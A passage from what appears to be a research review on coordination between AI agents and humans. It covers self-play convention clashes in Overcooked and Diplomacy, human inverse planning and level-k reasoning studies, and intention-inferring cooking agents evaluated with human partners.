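| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two of the kitchens, separately trained agents had no trouble playing together, presumably because there are few good ways to play there. In the other three, training from varied starts raised cross-play scores a lot, even though none of the agents had practised with another. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations caused most of the original problem and that these kitchens are a poor test of coordination. Their conclusion fits Forced Coordination best. In Coordination Ring, the agents still scored 71 points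 less with each other than with copies of themselves.

The saved situations also came from games among the same agents that later played together, so the agents had practised in the kinds of situations their test partners create. Gessler and colleagues did not run the experiment with people, so their result doesn't show that varied starts would have helped as much with human partners. It does weaken the claim that the agent in the 2019 study did better because it had learned about people in particular.

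To test what happens when conventions matter, the researchers built new kitchens in which only one cook can see which soup the customer wants. In one of them, that cook can press a button that shows the recipe to both cooks but deducts a few points. Self-play agents avoid the deduction by inventing a signal, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. They average 154 points with themselves and −55 with each other, because a cook who misreads the signal may repeatedly deliver the wrong soup, and each wrong delivery loses points. Varied starts raised the cross-play score only to −17; an agent can be familiar with an onion on the middle counter and still not know what another agent means by it.

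### DORA in the seven-player game

The same problem arises in Diplomacy without messages, which isn't purely cooperative. Suppose France and England want to drive a German unit out of Belgium, and each has one unit next to it. If France attacks and England supports the attack, they win by two units to one, and the reverse works just as well. If both attack, or both order support for an attack that the other doesn't make, the German unit stays. As with the levers, there are two good conventions, but both players must follow the same one. A real turn may contain several such choices, and a support order has no effect unless it exactly matches the move it supports.

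Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA for the full game, again without human data, and tested it against two earlier agents that learned from human games. DipNet imitates people's orders. SearchBot, from *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, starts from an imitation model and searches for better orders. The table also includes a human-start agent, which began as an imitation model and improved by self-play. Each figure is the average score of one copy of the agent on the left against six copies of the agent at the top. An equal share would be 14.3%.

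| One copy of | Six of DipNet | Six of SearchBot | Six of DORA | Six of the human-start agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-start agent | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

A lone SearchBot among six DORAs got almost nothing, and a lone DORA among six SearchBots also got less than an equal share. The first result by itself might suggest that DORA was simply the stronger player, but each agent did badly when surrounded by copies of the other. That can't happen in a two-player game, where one of the two agents has to come out at least level.

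A second training run of DORA supports the view that different conventions explain this better than a difference in strength. The two runs used the same method and differed only in their random starting point. One copy of the original DORA scored 7.5% against six copies from the second run, and one copy from the second run scored 3.2% against six of the original. If either had been stronger, its single copy should have scored above 14.3%, an equal share among seven players. Bakhtin and colleagues infer that the runs had reached different equilibria, though they did not identify the habits that clashed.

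DORA had only moderate difficulty with human-like agents. It scored 11.0% against SearchBot, not far below an equal share, and 22.8% against the weaker DipNet, well above one. But SearchBot's score against DipNet was more than twice DORA's. These opponents were all models of people, and may have handled unusual play worse than people would.

Starting from human data helped a lot, but self-play gradually undid some of the gain. The human-start agent scored highest, 36.3% against six SearchBots, when Bakhtin and colleagues used a fixed imitation model to suggest possible orders during training and stopped early. With six times as much training, its score fell to 28.4%. A version whose suggestions could change during self-play scored 20.5% at best. Bakhtin and colleagues later found that DORA, too, became worse at predicting human moves as training went on.

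That later study also tested a retrained DORA in 50 games, each against six people who knew that one player was a program but not which. DORA's average score was 13%, with a standard error of 3 points, and it ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who had played at least five games. An equal share among seven players is about 14%, so DORA was an average player in the full game despite being superhuman in the two-player version. The two versions of Diplodocus, which were trained to stay close to human play, averaged 26% to 27%.

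Three expert players reviewed DORA's games without knowing which agent had played them. All three criticised how it worked with others. One thought it misjudged what people were likely to do, for example by repeatedly expecting a neighbour not to attack and not allowing for revenge. Another noticed that it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. But two of the experts also criticised tactics that didn't involve cooperation. So its results with people, unlike the matches between training runs, don't separate poor cooperation from poor play.

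### Games with more players where self-play does work

Having more than two players doesn't always cause this trouble. Brown and Sandholm trained Pluribus to play six-player poker through self-play, with no human data. The computing for its basic strategy cost about $144. Pluribus also searched for better actions during play, but it never adjusted to particular opponents. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (a fixed opening bet) per hand, a very high rate at that level. In another 10,000 hands, two professionals each played alone against five copies of Pluribus, and the program won 32 thousandths per hand.

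No theorem guaranteed this result. Brown and Sandholm describe a game in which players choose places on a ring and try to be as far from each other as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibria. If each player works out a different equilibrium, they will probably end up unevenly spaced.

MacQueen and Wright offer one explanation of why poker is easier. Some games with many players are close to a collection of two-player contests. In such a collection, each player's total is the sum of their results against each of the others, and one player's gain in a contest is the other's loss. If an equilibrium of the whole game is also close to an equilibrium in each contest, a policy learned by self-play can't do much worse against new players than it did in training.

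A game with three players shows that the second condition is necessary. Players 1 and 2 may each attack the other or attack player 0, who may relax or defend. Attacking player 0 wins a point if player 0 is relaxed. Attacking the rival wins a point only if the rival is attacking player 0. In one equilibrium, players 1 and 2 attack each other, player 0 relaxes, and everyone scores zero. Neither attacker gains by switching to player 0 alone, because it would lose the point it won to its rival. But if both switch at once, player 0 loses 2 points, so player 0's equilibrium strategy is safe only while the other two attack each other.

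In Leduc poker, a much smaller game than the one Pluribus plays, MacQueen and Wright found that self-play produced policies that roughly meet both conditions. It is plausible but unproven that this also explains Pluribus's success in full poker. Diplomacy divides less neatly into separate contests. In the earlier Burgundy example, Italy's attack on Marseille decided whether France could keep Germany out, so the result between France and Germany depended on a third player.

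Self-play agents have also done well on teams with people in the video games Dota 2 and Capture the Flag. Carroll and colleagues point out that such a team may win because the agent is a very strong player, even if it coordinates poorly with its human teammates. In most Overcooked kitchens, an agent has less chance to make up for poor coordination with individual skill, and in the Forced Coordination kitchen neither cook can serve a soup alone.

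## How people infer goals and beliefs from moves

Two people working in a kitchen together for the first time can infer each other's goals by watching where the other goes. A cook who walks towards the plates probably wants a plate. Psychologists model this as inverse planning, in which the observer works out which goals or beliefs would make the observed actions sensible. When players act at the same moment, they can't watch each other's moves first, so each has to predict the others' choices by considering how they think.

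### From an action to a goal

An observer who uses inverse planning assumes that the other player acts sensibly but not perfectly. The usual way to write this is

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × utility).

The left side is the probability of an action for a player who has a certain goal, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The utility is what the action is worth to that player, minus a penalty for things such as the distance left to walk. The number β sets how reliably the player picks the best action. When β is 0, all actions are equally likely, and when it is very large, the player almost always picks the best one. Suppose a cook who wants an onion can step towards the onions or away from them, and stepping away makes the remaining walk two steps longer. If each remaining step lowers the utility by 1, the cook steps towards the onions about 80% of the time when β is 0.7 and 98% of the time when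 β is 2.

The observer then works out how likely the observed action is under each possible goal and applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all goals).

Suppose the observer initially thinks the cook is equally likely to want an onion or a plate. The cook then takes a step that has a probability of 0.8 if she wants an onion and 0.3 if she wants a plate. The probability that she wants an onion is now 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 73%. If she takes a second step with the same two probabilities, it rises to 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.09), or 88%.

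The result depends on β, because a single step is weak evidence of what a player wants if that player often wanders. It also depends on which goals the observer considers. If the cook is going to look out of the window but the observer has considered only onions and plates, the calculation will still pick one of those two.

### Aliens in a maze

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compared this calculation with people's judgements. Sixteen people watched short animations of an "alien" moving through a small maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The 99 animations varied the path, the moment of the pause, the position of C and the shape of a wall in the middle.

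In some mazes the wall had a gap, which gave the alien a shortcut to B. If the alien walked round the wall anyway, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when its latest steps fitted both goals equally well. Inverse planning predicts this, because an alien heading for B would probably have used the gap. If the alien then turned clearly towards B, people switched to B at once. A model with one fixed goal could not reproduce this switch, because the earlier steps still counted as evidence against B. A model in which the goal occasionally changes reproduced it, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

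But a much simpler rule that used only the alien's latest movement reached 0.96. In most of the animations, the latest step pointed to the same goal as the whole path, so the rule's predictions could hardly differ from those based on the whole path. When another 16 people saw a longer path and judged the alien's goal at an earlier point, the simple rule also did well, reaching 0.91 compared with 0.95.

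In a third experiment, 23 people watched up to four walks by the same alien and then rated which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. In some conditions, the alien always made a detour through the same spot, wherever it began. People inferred that it wanted to visit that spot and expected it to do so again. This inference was stronger when the detour was long and after they had seen it several times. A model that allowed for one stop on the way to the final goal had a correlation of 0.96 with their ratings. The correlation was only 0.54 for the rule based on the latest movement, even after the researchers extended the rule to make such predictions.

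People therefore infer goals from more than the direction of movement, at least when a task calls for it, but no single version of inverse planning was best in every experiment. The version that allowed for a stop on the way had a correlation of only 0.58 in the second experiment, and the version that allowed for changing goals did no better than the simple rule in the third. The theory explains how people choose among possible goals, but in these experiments the researchers supplied the kinds of goal to consider.

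### When the other person may be wrong

The alien could see the whole maze, but players in many games can't see everything, so they may act sensibly on a false belief. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended inverse planning to such cases.

In the main example, a hungry student comes out of an office and sees a Korean food truck. A Lebanese or Mexican truck may be parked behind the building, or the space may be empty. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that the student likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

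The model reaches this conclusion by considering beliefs and desires together. It multiplies four probabilities:

P(beliefs, desires, what the student sees, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | what the student sees, old belief) × P(what the student sees | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation).

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why goals and beliefs can't be inferred separately. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the student walks past the Korean truck if they expect their favourite truck to be behind the building, and a 10% chance otherwise. When they see the Lebanese truck, there is a 10% chance that they turn back if it is their favourite, and a 90% chance if it isn't. The table shows the product of the two probabilities for each combination of belief and preference.

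| Favourite truck | Expected Lebanese | Expected Mexican | Expected an empty space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Lebanese | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mexican | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The entries add up to 1.37. If all nine combinations were equally likely at first, the probability that the student both prefers Mexican food and expected to find it is 0.81 ÷ 1.37, or 59%. The probability that Mexican is the favourite, whatever the student expected, is 72%.

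Baker and colleagues showed 16 people 73 such scenes and asked them to rate how much the walker liked each truck and what the walker had first believed about the hidden space. In a second experiment, 176 people online had to infer the locations of three food carts instead. They knew that the walker preferred the Afghan cart to the Burmese one and the Burmese to the Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. If the walker looked at the north spot, went to check the west one and then came back to eat at the north spot, people inferred that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan one in the west. The Afghan cart must have been closed, or the walker would have stayed there. A driver reasons in a similar way when inferring an unseen pedestrian from a row of stopped cars.

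The table compares the full model with three simpler ones. The figures are correlations with people's average ratings.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker always knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The second and third rows show that people take account of both false beliefs and effort. The motion-cue model, which adds up how far the walker moved towards each place, is a stronger alternative to the full model. It predicted belief ratings equally well, but the researchers had to fit 10 weights to people's answers in the first experiment and 48 in the second, whereas they fitted only β in the full model. Even with the extra weights, it did worse on desires and on the hidden carts, though its score for the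 carts is very uncertain.

The scenes fell into seven broad types, such as going straight to the nearest truck or turning back after a look. Despite its fit of 0.91 for desires, the model predicted the differences between these types well but not the small differences in desire ratings within a type. Baker and colleagues also left out five scenes in which no rational plan would explain the walk, so the results provide little evidence about how people interpret behaviour that makes no sense to them.

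The same approach can cover goals that concern another player. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) proposed a model of how people judge from someone's movements whether that person is trying to help or hinder someone else.

### Guessing what others will guess

In Diplomacy, all the players reveal their orders at the same time, so each has to predict what the others will do. Economists study this kind of prediction with a guessing game. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

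A player's depth of reasoning, or level, is the number of steps of "what I think you think I will do" they take. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others, and the average of such guesses is about 50. A level-1 player expects this and guesses 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33 and so guesses 22, and a level-3 player guesses 15. With more steps the guess approaches 0, which is the only equilibrium. If the guesses were any higher, whoever had named the highest number could improve their chances by lowering it.

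Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the two-thirds game with 67 people in four groups, with a prize of about $13 a round. In the first round the average guess was about 37, so the target was about 25. Nobody guessed 0, which would have lost. About half the guesses were close to 33 or 22, with few in between, and no more than 10% were at level 3 or deeper.

Nagel also changed the fraction. When the target was half the average, guesses gathered near 25 and 12.5. When it was four-thirds of the average, most people guessed above 50, near 67 or 89. In all three versions the common guesses were one or two steps from 50, so people were probably not just drawn to certain numbers.

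Each group played four rounds and saw all the guesses after each one. Nagel found that people did not learn to think further ahead, even though the median guess in each group playing the two-thirds game fell from around 30 to 10 or less. The most common guess stayed two steps below the previous round's average. A simpler explanation fitted 73% of the changes people made after a round they had not won: those who had guessed too high a fraction of the previous round's average chose a lower fraction the next time, and those who had guessed too low a fraction chose a higher one.

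Nagel reports that Stahl and Wilson (1994) found similar behavior in several other games that people played only once. Their players reasoned one or two steps ahead or chose the equilibrium.

A level-2 player in this scheme makes an odd assumption, that every other player is at level 1. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume instead that players expect a mixture of all the levels below their own, in the right proportions, but don't realise that anyone else thinks as deeply as they do. The share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

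f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k ÷ k!,

where τ is the average number of steps. If τ is 1.5, 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3 and 7% deeper. A level-2 player then expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. Their average guess would be 40, so the level-2 player says 27 rather than 22. A level-3 player says 24, and the guesses of even deeper thinkers settle at about 22, because they expect plenty of people to guess high.

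In 24 sets of data from guessing games, the median estimate of τ was 1.61. Values between 1 and 2 fitted nearly 100 games, including some in which people reach the equilibrium on their first attempt, such as deciding whether to enter a market with room for only a few firms. If the average level is 1.5, more than half of all players are at level 0 or 1 and don't account for any thinking by the other players. They reason much less about others than the practised observer in the kitchen example does, though theory of mind is harder to use in a new game with numbers than when watching someone walk towards the vegetables.

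A low guess can mean that a player couldn't reason any further, or that they could but doubted others would. The two-player version of the game helps separate these explanations. With two players, two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number, so 0 can never lose. Anyone who works this out should choose 0, even if they don't trust the other player's reasoning. The cognitive hierarchy model predicts that everyone above level 0 will choose 0, which is 78% of players when τ is 1.5. Camerer and colleagues report that people do choose 0 more often with two players than with three, but not nearly as often as the model predicts. Doubts about others therefore can't be the whole explanation, because many players miss an answer that doesn't depend on what others do.

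The contrast is also consistent with what self-play can guarantee. The two-player game is in effect zero-sum because the prize is fixed, so a program that had learned the equilibrium would never lose. The same program would have won nothing in the first round of Nagel's larger groups.

### The first game of something new

Most studies of human play use chess or another game that people know well. In *People use fast, flat goal-directed simulation to reason about novel problems*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead used 121 games, almost all new to their participants. The games were variations on tic-tac-toe, in which two players take turns putting pieces on a grid and usually try to make a line of a certain length. Some had unusual boards, some gave one player an extra move at the start, and in others the first player to complete a line lost.

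The researchers built a model of a beginner, the "Intuitive Gamer", which looks only one move ahead. It scores each possible move by adding up how much the move extends the player's own line, how much it blocks the opponent's, and how close it is to the centre. It picks a move by the same exponential rule as in inverse planning, so better moves are more likely but not certain. The model estimates whether a game is fair by simulating about six complete games between two such beginners and checking who wins.

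In the first study, 238 people read the rules of several games and, without playing them, estimated the chances of a draw and of a win for the first player. The model explained 81% of the variation in their average judgements from game to game. That is about as much as any model could explain, since the answers of one half of the participants explained only 82% of the variation in the other half's. A version that searched about five moves ahead explained 66%, a much heavier search of the kind used in game-playing programs explained 60%, and random play explained 48%.

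Another 302 people then played one round each of 40 of the new games and tic-tac-toe against each other. Over 9,892 moves, the one-step model assigned the chosen move, on average, about 1.7 times the probability that the deeper version did, and about twice the probability under random play. It was the best of the three for 37 of the 41 games. In a third study, 314 people watched recorded games and predicted the next move, and the one-step model also came closest to their predictions.

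The deeper model often mispredicted people's moves because it searched too far ahead. It put most of its probability on a few strong moves that look strange to a beginner. When its search showed that a position was lost against perfect play, it rated every move as equally good, while people kept building lines and blocking their opponent. People also overlooked winning moves on crowded boards, which neither model predicted. A program that assumes its opponent can find the same moves it can would misjudge these players, much as the chess engine Leela misjudged its weaker partner.

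The one-step model did poorly in the games where completing a line loses. Near the end of a game, deeper versions predicted moves about as well as the one-step model, perhaps because fewer moves were left to think about. These results are about beginners, but adding an engine's search improved predictions of the strongest chess players' moves.

The "Intuitive Gamer" also makes little use of theory of mind. It takes the opponent's goal of making a line from the rules and checks whether a move gets in the way, but it doesn't infer what this particular opponent is planning. That was enough to predict most first attempts at these games. Collins and colleagues studied only purely competitive games and left cooperative ones to later work. In a kitchen, where a partner could be about to do any of several useful things, a player couldn't tell from the rules alone what the partner wants.

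### Good predictions from the wrong process

A model can predict people's answers without reaching them the way people do. Baker and colleagues claim that people's judgements about beliefs and desires depend on each other as their model describes, but not that people go through every combination of beliefs and desires at every step. Someone watching the student walk among the food trucks could first infer the student's tastes from the whole walk, then work out what the student must have expected. In larger settings, checking every combination would soon become impossible for a person or a computer.

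Behaviour in a game leaves even more room for other explanations, because an observer sees only what the players do. When a cook leaves the vegetables to a teammate who is nearer, the cook may have inferred the teammate's intention or may just have compared distances. Lim and colleagues point out that their own artificial cook does infer intentions, but that its decisions also amount to comparing distances.

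Quantal response models are an alternative to models of depth of reasoning. In these models, players choose better options more often than worse ones and expect others to do the same, without counting steps of reasoning. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) proves that the cognitive hierarchy model is a special case of one such model, in which players underestimate how strongly others respond to payoffs. Experiments designed to distinguish the approaches found clear signs of noisy choice and, in some games, of players who underestimate others. A cluster of guesses around 22 is therefore not enough to show that people reasoned in two separate steps.

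Asking people what they expect gives better evidence. In *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions* (Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona, 2017), one group played games and another predicted the first group's choices. Participants often expected a few players to follow a naive strategy and others to choose the best response to it. This supports the idea that people expect a mixture of shallow and deeper thinkers, however they work out their own moves.

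The experiments on goals and beliefs have a different limit, because they made the inference easy. The instructions said that the moving figure had a goal, a trail on the screen showed where it had been, and the only task was to answer questions about it. The results show that adults can infer goals and beliefs accurately under those conditions, but people may not make these inferences while they are busy with their own task in a game.

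Inverse planning is also only as reliable as its assumption that the other player is sensible. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may expect others to be more rational than they are. The assumption could also mislead someone playing with a self-play agent, for a different reason. If the agent puts an onion on the middle counter to signal a certain recipe, the person will probably look for an ordinary purpose, such as passing the onion across, and infer an intention the agent never had.

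## Giving an artificial teammate a model of intentions

Researchers can build inverse planning into an agent so that it infers what its partner is doing and chooses its own task accordingly. Such agents usually do better than agents that ignore their partners. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from inferring intentions, or whether it also occurs in fast games with people.

### A cook that gives way

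The artificial cook that Lim and colleagues built needs no training. It gives each available subtask a value: 10 for picking up an ingredient, 20 for chopping, 40 for cooking, 50 for scooping soup into a dish and 100 for serving it. It subtracts one point for each step it would have to walk, picks a subtask by the exponential rule with β set to 0.5, and takes the shortest path there. These values guide its choices but do not count towards the team's score.

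A cook that does only this is a plain planner. It can see the whole kitchen and all the orders, but takes no account of what its partner is about to do. The version with an intention model adds three steps:

1. It looks at the partner's last action and uses Bayes' rule to estimate which subtask the partner is pursuing, treating all subtasks as equally likely beforehand.
2. If the partner seems to want the same subtask and would gain more from it, the agent drops that subtask.
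3. It removes the subtask from its list and chooses again.

Suppose a finished soup is 15 steps from the agent and 12 from its partner, and raw onions are 5 steps from the agent in the other direction. The soup is worth 50 − 15 = 35 and the onions 10 − 5 = 5, so a plain planner almost always heads for the soup. If the partner also heads for the soup, it gets there first, and the planner has walked 12 steps for nothing and must walk back. An agent with the intention model sees the partner step towards the soup and goes for the onions instead.

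### People and agents in five kitchens

Lim and colleagues recruited 111 people. Of these, 27 played with a plain planner, 28 played with an agent that had the intention model, and the other 56 played in pairs. Everyone played five kitchens for 500 time steps each. A soup earned up to 150 points, depending on how quickly the team served it. The human pairs could not talk, gesture or make eye contact, so they had no more ways to communicate than the agents did. The researchers also ran simulations with two agents.

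The table shows how many points per kitchen a team gained when one agent had the intention model instead of being a plain planner.

| The agent's partner | Points gained | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 121.8 | 69.7 to 173.9 |
| An agent with the intention model | 60.9 | 50.2 to 71.6 |
| A plain planner | 26.8 | 16.5 to 37.1 |

Two plain planners averaged about 488 points per kitchen, and giving one of them the model raised that score by only about 5%. Giving the model to the second planner as well added more than twice as much. In simulations with larger teams, each agent with the model added more points as the number of cooks grew.

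Human pairs still scored highest. Some worked out that one cook could chop an onion and leave it for the other to collect from the far side of the chopping board. This took the first cook one step and the second three, while a cook working alone needed eight. None of the agents could have learned this. People may also play differently when they think their teammate is a program. In a different task, *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) found that teams did worse with a supposed AI teammate, even though a human expert controlled it.

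The intention model brought the largest relative gains in two open kitchens where the tasks lay far apart, and in a third with a long, winding route. Lim and colleagues suggest that avoiding a duplicated task saves more effort when the walk is longer. This is plausible, but plain planners also scored least in these three kitchens (131, 200 and 420 points, compared with 690 and 998 in the other two). A 50-point gain would be a 38% improvement in the lowest-scoring kitchen and 5% in the highest-scoring one. The researchers had also expected large gains in the other two kitchens, where each cook was closer to some of the tasks, but did not find them.

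### Inference or distance?

All agents give a subtask the same value, so the partner gains more from it only if the partner is closer. The agent therefore decides by comparing distances, and if both want a subtask and the partner is closer, the agent leaves it to the partner. The agent needs inference only to check that the partner wants the subtask. This check should help when the closer partner is busy with something else, because an agent that went by distance alone would leave the subtask undone.

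The experiment's baseline was weak because it ignored the partner's plans altogether, and no agent in the experiment relied on distance alone. The 122 points gained with human partners therefore show the value of taking the partner into account, but not how much of that gain depends on inferring intentions.

A method called Bayesian Delegation, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, tested in similar kitchens, comes closer to separating the two. Its agents consider how the whole team might have divided the work. With two cooks and two subtasks, such as chopping a tomato and chopping a lettuce, there are four possible allocations. The cooks can split the subtasks in two ways, or both work on the tomato, or both work on the lettuce. Each agent then does the following:

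1. It rules out allocations that include a subtask nobody can start yet, and gives a higher initial probability to those the team can finish quickly.
2. After every time step, it updates the probabilities using everyone's actions, including its own.
3. It picks the most probable allocation and does its own part.
4. When the set of available subtasks changes, it starts again from step 1.

The update extends inverse planning from one person's goal to the whole team:

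P(allocation | actions) ∝ P(allocation) × the product of P(action | that cook's subtask) over all cooks and time steps.

The agent interprets its own moves as an onlooker would, without using its private intentions, so agents that have seen the same moves tend to settle on the same allocation of subtasks. When two agents have different subtasks, each predicts the other's path and plans around it. When they share a subtask, each imagines a single planner controlling both of them and carries out its own part of the plan. This lets them pass food across a counter.

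Wang and colleagues compared Bayesian Delegation with four simpler agents, using three recipes in each of three kitchens. The table gives the average number of time steps taken, up to a limit of 100. Lower numbers are better.

| Agent | Two copies | Three copies | With one greedy partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 58.9 |
| Fixed beliefs: same initial probabilities, never updated | 37.6 | 41.3 | 63.3 |
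| Uniform start: all allocations equally likely at first, then updated | 50.4 | 56.8 | 60.7 |
| Divide and conquer: never puts two cooks on one subtask | 71.6 | 67.2 | 70.6 |
| Greedy: does whatever it can finish soonest, ignoring its partner | 71.1 | 75.9 | 71.1 |

Bayesian Delegation took half as long as the greedy agent, which is much like a plain planner. But when two copies of the agent with fixed beliefs played together, they were only 2.3 steps slower than Bayesian Delegation, even though they learned nothing from each other's moves. That difference is about as large as the statistical uncertainty. Most of the improvement in two-cook teams therefore came from a sensible first guess about who should do what and from the ability to share a subtask.

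Watching the other cooks helped more in teams of three, where it saved about seven steps. It also helped when a counter divided the kitchen and the cooks were making a salad, which they could assemble in several orders. Agents that did not update their beliefs sometimes got stuck, one holding a plate and the other lettuce, with neither putting its item down. With the simplest recipe in an open kitchen, all five kinds of agent did about equally well.

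Wang and colleagues also asked 45 people to watch two agents and judge who was doing which subtask. Bayesian Delegation came closer to their judgements than the simpler agents did, although the researchers had chosen its value of β to fit those judgements. They did not test it with a human partner.

These agents can infer only the subtasks that researchers have listed for them. Learning does not necessarily remove this limit. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network to recognise a partner's intentions, but only from a fixed list of actions such as picking up an onion. If a person tries a trick that isn't on the list, the agent will probably mistake it for something else.

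### When both partners give way

Lim and colleagues' agent reasons only one level deep. It considers what its partner wants, but not what the partner thinks the agent wants. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that a pair can fail when both partners reason to the same depth. They built cooks from a language model and fixed each one's depth of reasoning at level 0, 1 or 2.

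Suppose two cooks want to step into the same square. Two level-0 cooks, which ignore their partners, both move and block each other, while two level-1 cooks each wait for the other to go. If one cook is level-0 and the other is level-1, the level-0 cook goes first and the level-1 cook waits. In a small symmetrical kitchen with a limit of 100 time steps, two level-0 cooks never delivered a soup. Two level-1 cooks took 96 steps on average, counting failures as 100, while pairs one level apart took 44 to 51.

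Two of Lim and colleagues' agents worked well together even though both reasoned one level deep. This is probably because the cook closer to a task keeps it and the other leaves it, so they don't both give way. In a symmetrical kitchen, the two cooks can be equally close, and then distance doesn't determine which one keeps the task.

Mu and colleagues also built an adaptive agent, which tracks which depth has best predicted its partner's moves and responds to that. It finished in about 44 to 58 steps with partners of every fixed depth. But two copies of one version scored nothing in a simple game that required them to choose different options, because both kept adapting at once. A version that chose partly at random mostly avoided this. Depth also mattered less in a three-option game where any move by the partner had two good replies. None of the partners were people, so it isn't clear how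 often human teams run into this problem.

### A partner whose abilities are hidden

Sometimes an agent knows what its partner wants but not what the partner can do. *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in Gnomes at Night, a board game in which two players take turns moving one token through a maze. Each player sees different walls and can move the token only where those walls allow. Before handing over control, a player can mark a route of several squares they want the other to follow.

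The partner communicates its intention, so the agent doesn't have to infer it. The agent does have to infer where the partner's walls are. At first, it gives every possible move on the partner's side a 50% chance of being open. It then treats a move the partner makes as strong evidence that the way is open, but a move the partner passes up as only weak evidence of a wall, since the partner may have had no reason to go there. With weights of 3 and 0.2 for these two kinds of evidence, for example, one observation raises the probability that a move is open to 80% if the partner makes it and lowers it to 45% if the partner passes it up.

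The agent then searches ahead through possible moves by both players. It allows for the chance that a wall will block the partner and adds a small bonus for squares on the requested route. Squares later in the route earn a larger bonus, so the agent can take a shortcut if it finds one.

Eighteen students each played three games with this agent and three with each of two others. It succeeded in ten more of its 54 games (18.5 percentage points) than an agent that followed the shortest path, and in three more (5.6 points) than one that used the request only to break ties between moves. Participants found it less frustrating than the other agents, though some became annoyed when it seemed to ignore their route. The study supports using a partner's stated plan, but does not test whether an agent can infer that plan itself.

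### Feeling understood without scoring more

The strongest evidence against a general benefit comes from *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). In mutual theory of mind, a person and an agent each try to work out what the other is doing. The study analysed the games of 68 people who made burgers in real time with an agent based on GPT-4o mini. One version of the agent had a theory-of-mind module that summarised the person's habits and suggested how the agent should adapt. Each person played three games with each version, without knowing which had the module. The table gives the average of their best scores.

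| Who could send messages | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |

The module made no significant difference to the score in any group. But people felt that the agent with the module understood them better, and this effect was modest but statistically clear. Most of them judged this by whether the agent complemented their actions rather than repeating them.

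Several things could explain why the scores didn't improve. The module ran only once every 75 time steps in a game of 500, so its conclusions could be out of date by the time the agent used them. Both versions also fell back on the same hand-written rules for routine work, which already made them competent. And because Zhang and colleagues compared each person's best game, they could have missed a benefit from preventing bad games.

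With a rule-based partner, the agent averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. People can adapt to an agent in ways that a rule-based partner can't, so the module might have less to improve when the partner is human. But each version played only ten games with the rule-based partner, and the scores varied so much that the 20.5-point difference could be due to chance.

Other real-time studies report better scores. *DPMT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) combines a small, fast language model that chooses the next task with a larger one that reasons about the partner's knowledge, style and intentions. With people who followed a set strategy, the agent averaged 101 to 121 points across three kitchens, compared with 9 to 44 without the reasoning about the partner. The full agent also did better with 30 people who played as they liked, and they rated it about 4 out of 5, compared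 with about 2 for the version without that reasoning.

However, an earlier language-model agent scored 60 to 99 in the same three kitchens, far more than the version without the reasoning. Removing the reasoning seems to have left an unusually weak agent, which exaggerates the benefit of the reasoning. The full agent beat the earlier one by 17 to 41 points, but the two also differed in other ways.

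The group behind the burger study has since built another agent, which reasons slowly about its partner in the background while simple rules keep the cook moving. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* that it achieved higher scores and ratings with people than other language-model agents did. They credit both the model of the partner and the way the agent reviews its own play.

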